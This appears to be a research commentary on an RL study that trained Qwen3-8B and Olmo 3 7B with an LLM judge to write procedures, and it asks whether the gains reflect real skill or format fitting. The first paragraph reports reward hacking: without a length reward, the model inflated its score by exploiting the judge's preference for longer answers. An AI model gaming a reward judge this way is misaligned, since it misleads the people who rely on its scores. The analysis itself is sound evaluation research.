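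Training with a length reward raised Qwen3-8B's score from 38.5 to 48.6. In a preliminary run without that reward, the score reached 67.0, and the responses were about 50% longer than the reference instructions. Chang and colleagues treat the extra gain as exploitation of the judge's preference for longer responses, although some of the added words may have supplied details that a reader needs.

They also had other judges score the same responses. Qwen3-8B gained 10.1 points under the judge used in training, 8.8 under GPT-5 and 8.0 under Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 isn't an independent check, because the training judge was trained on GPT-5's labels. Gemini is a better check, but it was also much stricter, scoring the model at only 20.1 before training, so the difference between 10.1 and 8.0 can't be taken as the part of the gain that came from format fitting.

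To test whether the gains came from learning the task's format, Chang and colleagues applied the same SFT and reinforcement learning to copies of Olmo 3 7B saved at different points in pretraining. SFT added between 3.39 and 5.36 points. The further gain from reinforcement learning grew from 3.56 points for a copy saved 10% of the way through pretraining to 20.33 for the final one. If reinforcement learning had taught only the format, the early copy should have gained about as much as the final one, because it could also learn to number its steps.

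That argument has a weakness, because a response may need both a valid procedure and the right format to score. Suppose training raises the share of well-formatted responses from 50% to 100%. A model that produces valid procedures 10% of the time would gain 5 points, and one that does so 40% of the time would gain 20, although both learned only the format. In this study, however, the models had little formatting left to learn. A copy from about 10% of the way through pretraining wrote the wrong number of steps in 6.7% of its responses, compared with 3.4% for the copy from the end of the main pretraining stage. SFT had also come before reinforcement learning. Format fitting alone is therefore unlikely to explain a 20-point gain, at least if format means the layout of the steps.

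The other format test limited training to certain topics. Chang and colleagues reasoned that learning a format should help on every topic, including those left out of training.

| Training topics for Qwen3-8B | Gain on all 14 topics | Gain on food | Gain on science |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 10.10 | 9.94 | 6.92 |
| Science, mathematics and technology only | 9.41 | 7.53 | 8.42 |
| Food and dining only | 5.55 | 8.13 | 1.90 |

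Training on science alone produced almost the whole gain, as format fitting would predict, but training on food alone produced only about half of it. With 7,000 test items, Wang's rule gives a margin of about 1.2 points either way, so the shortfall after training on food is too large to be explained by the choice of test items. Differences between training runs could still explain part of it. Even the science result doesn't favour format fitting over every alternative, because a general habit of including quantities and prerequisites would also help on every topic.

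Neither test separates elicitation from learning. A model that has read more text may already be able to write more valid procedures, and reinforcement learning may only make it write them more often. Or its wider knowledge may help it learn something new from the same training, such as checking that each step has what it needs. In either case, later copies would gain more. Chang and colleagues favour the view that reinforcement learning amplifies what pretraining supplied, but their data fit both explanations.

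The prompts already contained three examples, which weren't enough to bring out the performance the models reached after training, though a better prompt might have been. Sampling each copy many times before reinforcement learning would be more informative, but the judge makes too many mistakes for a simple count of successes to be reliable. It missed the fault in about 20% of the responses that most human annotators considered faulty. If those errors were independent, a model that never wrote a valid procedure would still have a 97% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in 16 attempts. People would have to read the apparent successes to find out whether the models had the skill before training.
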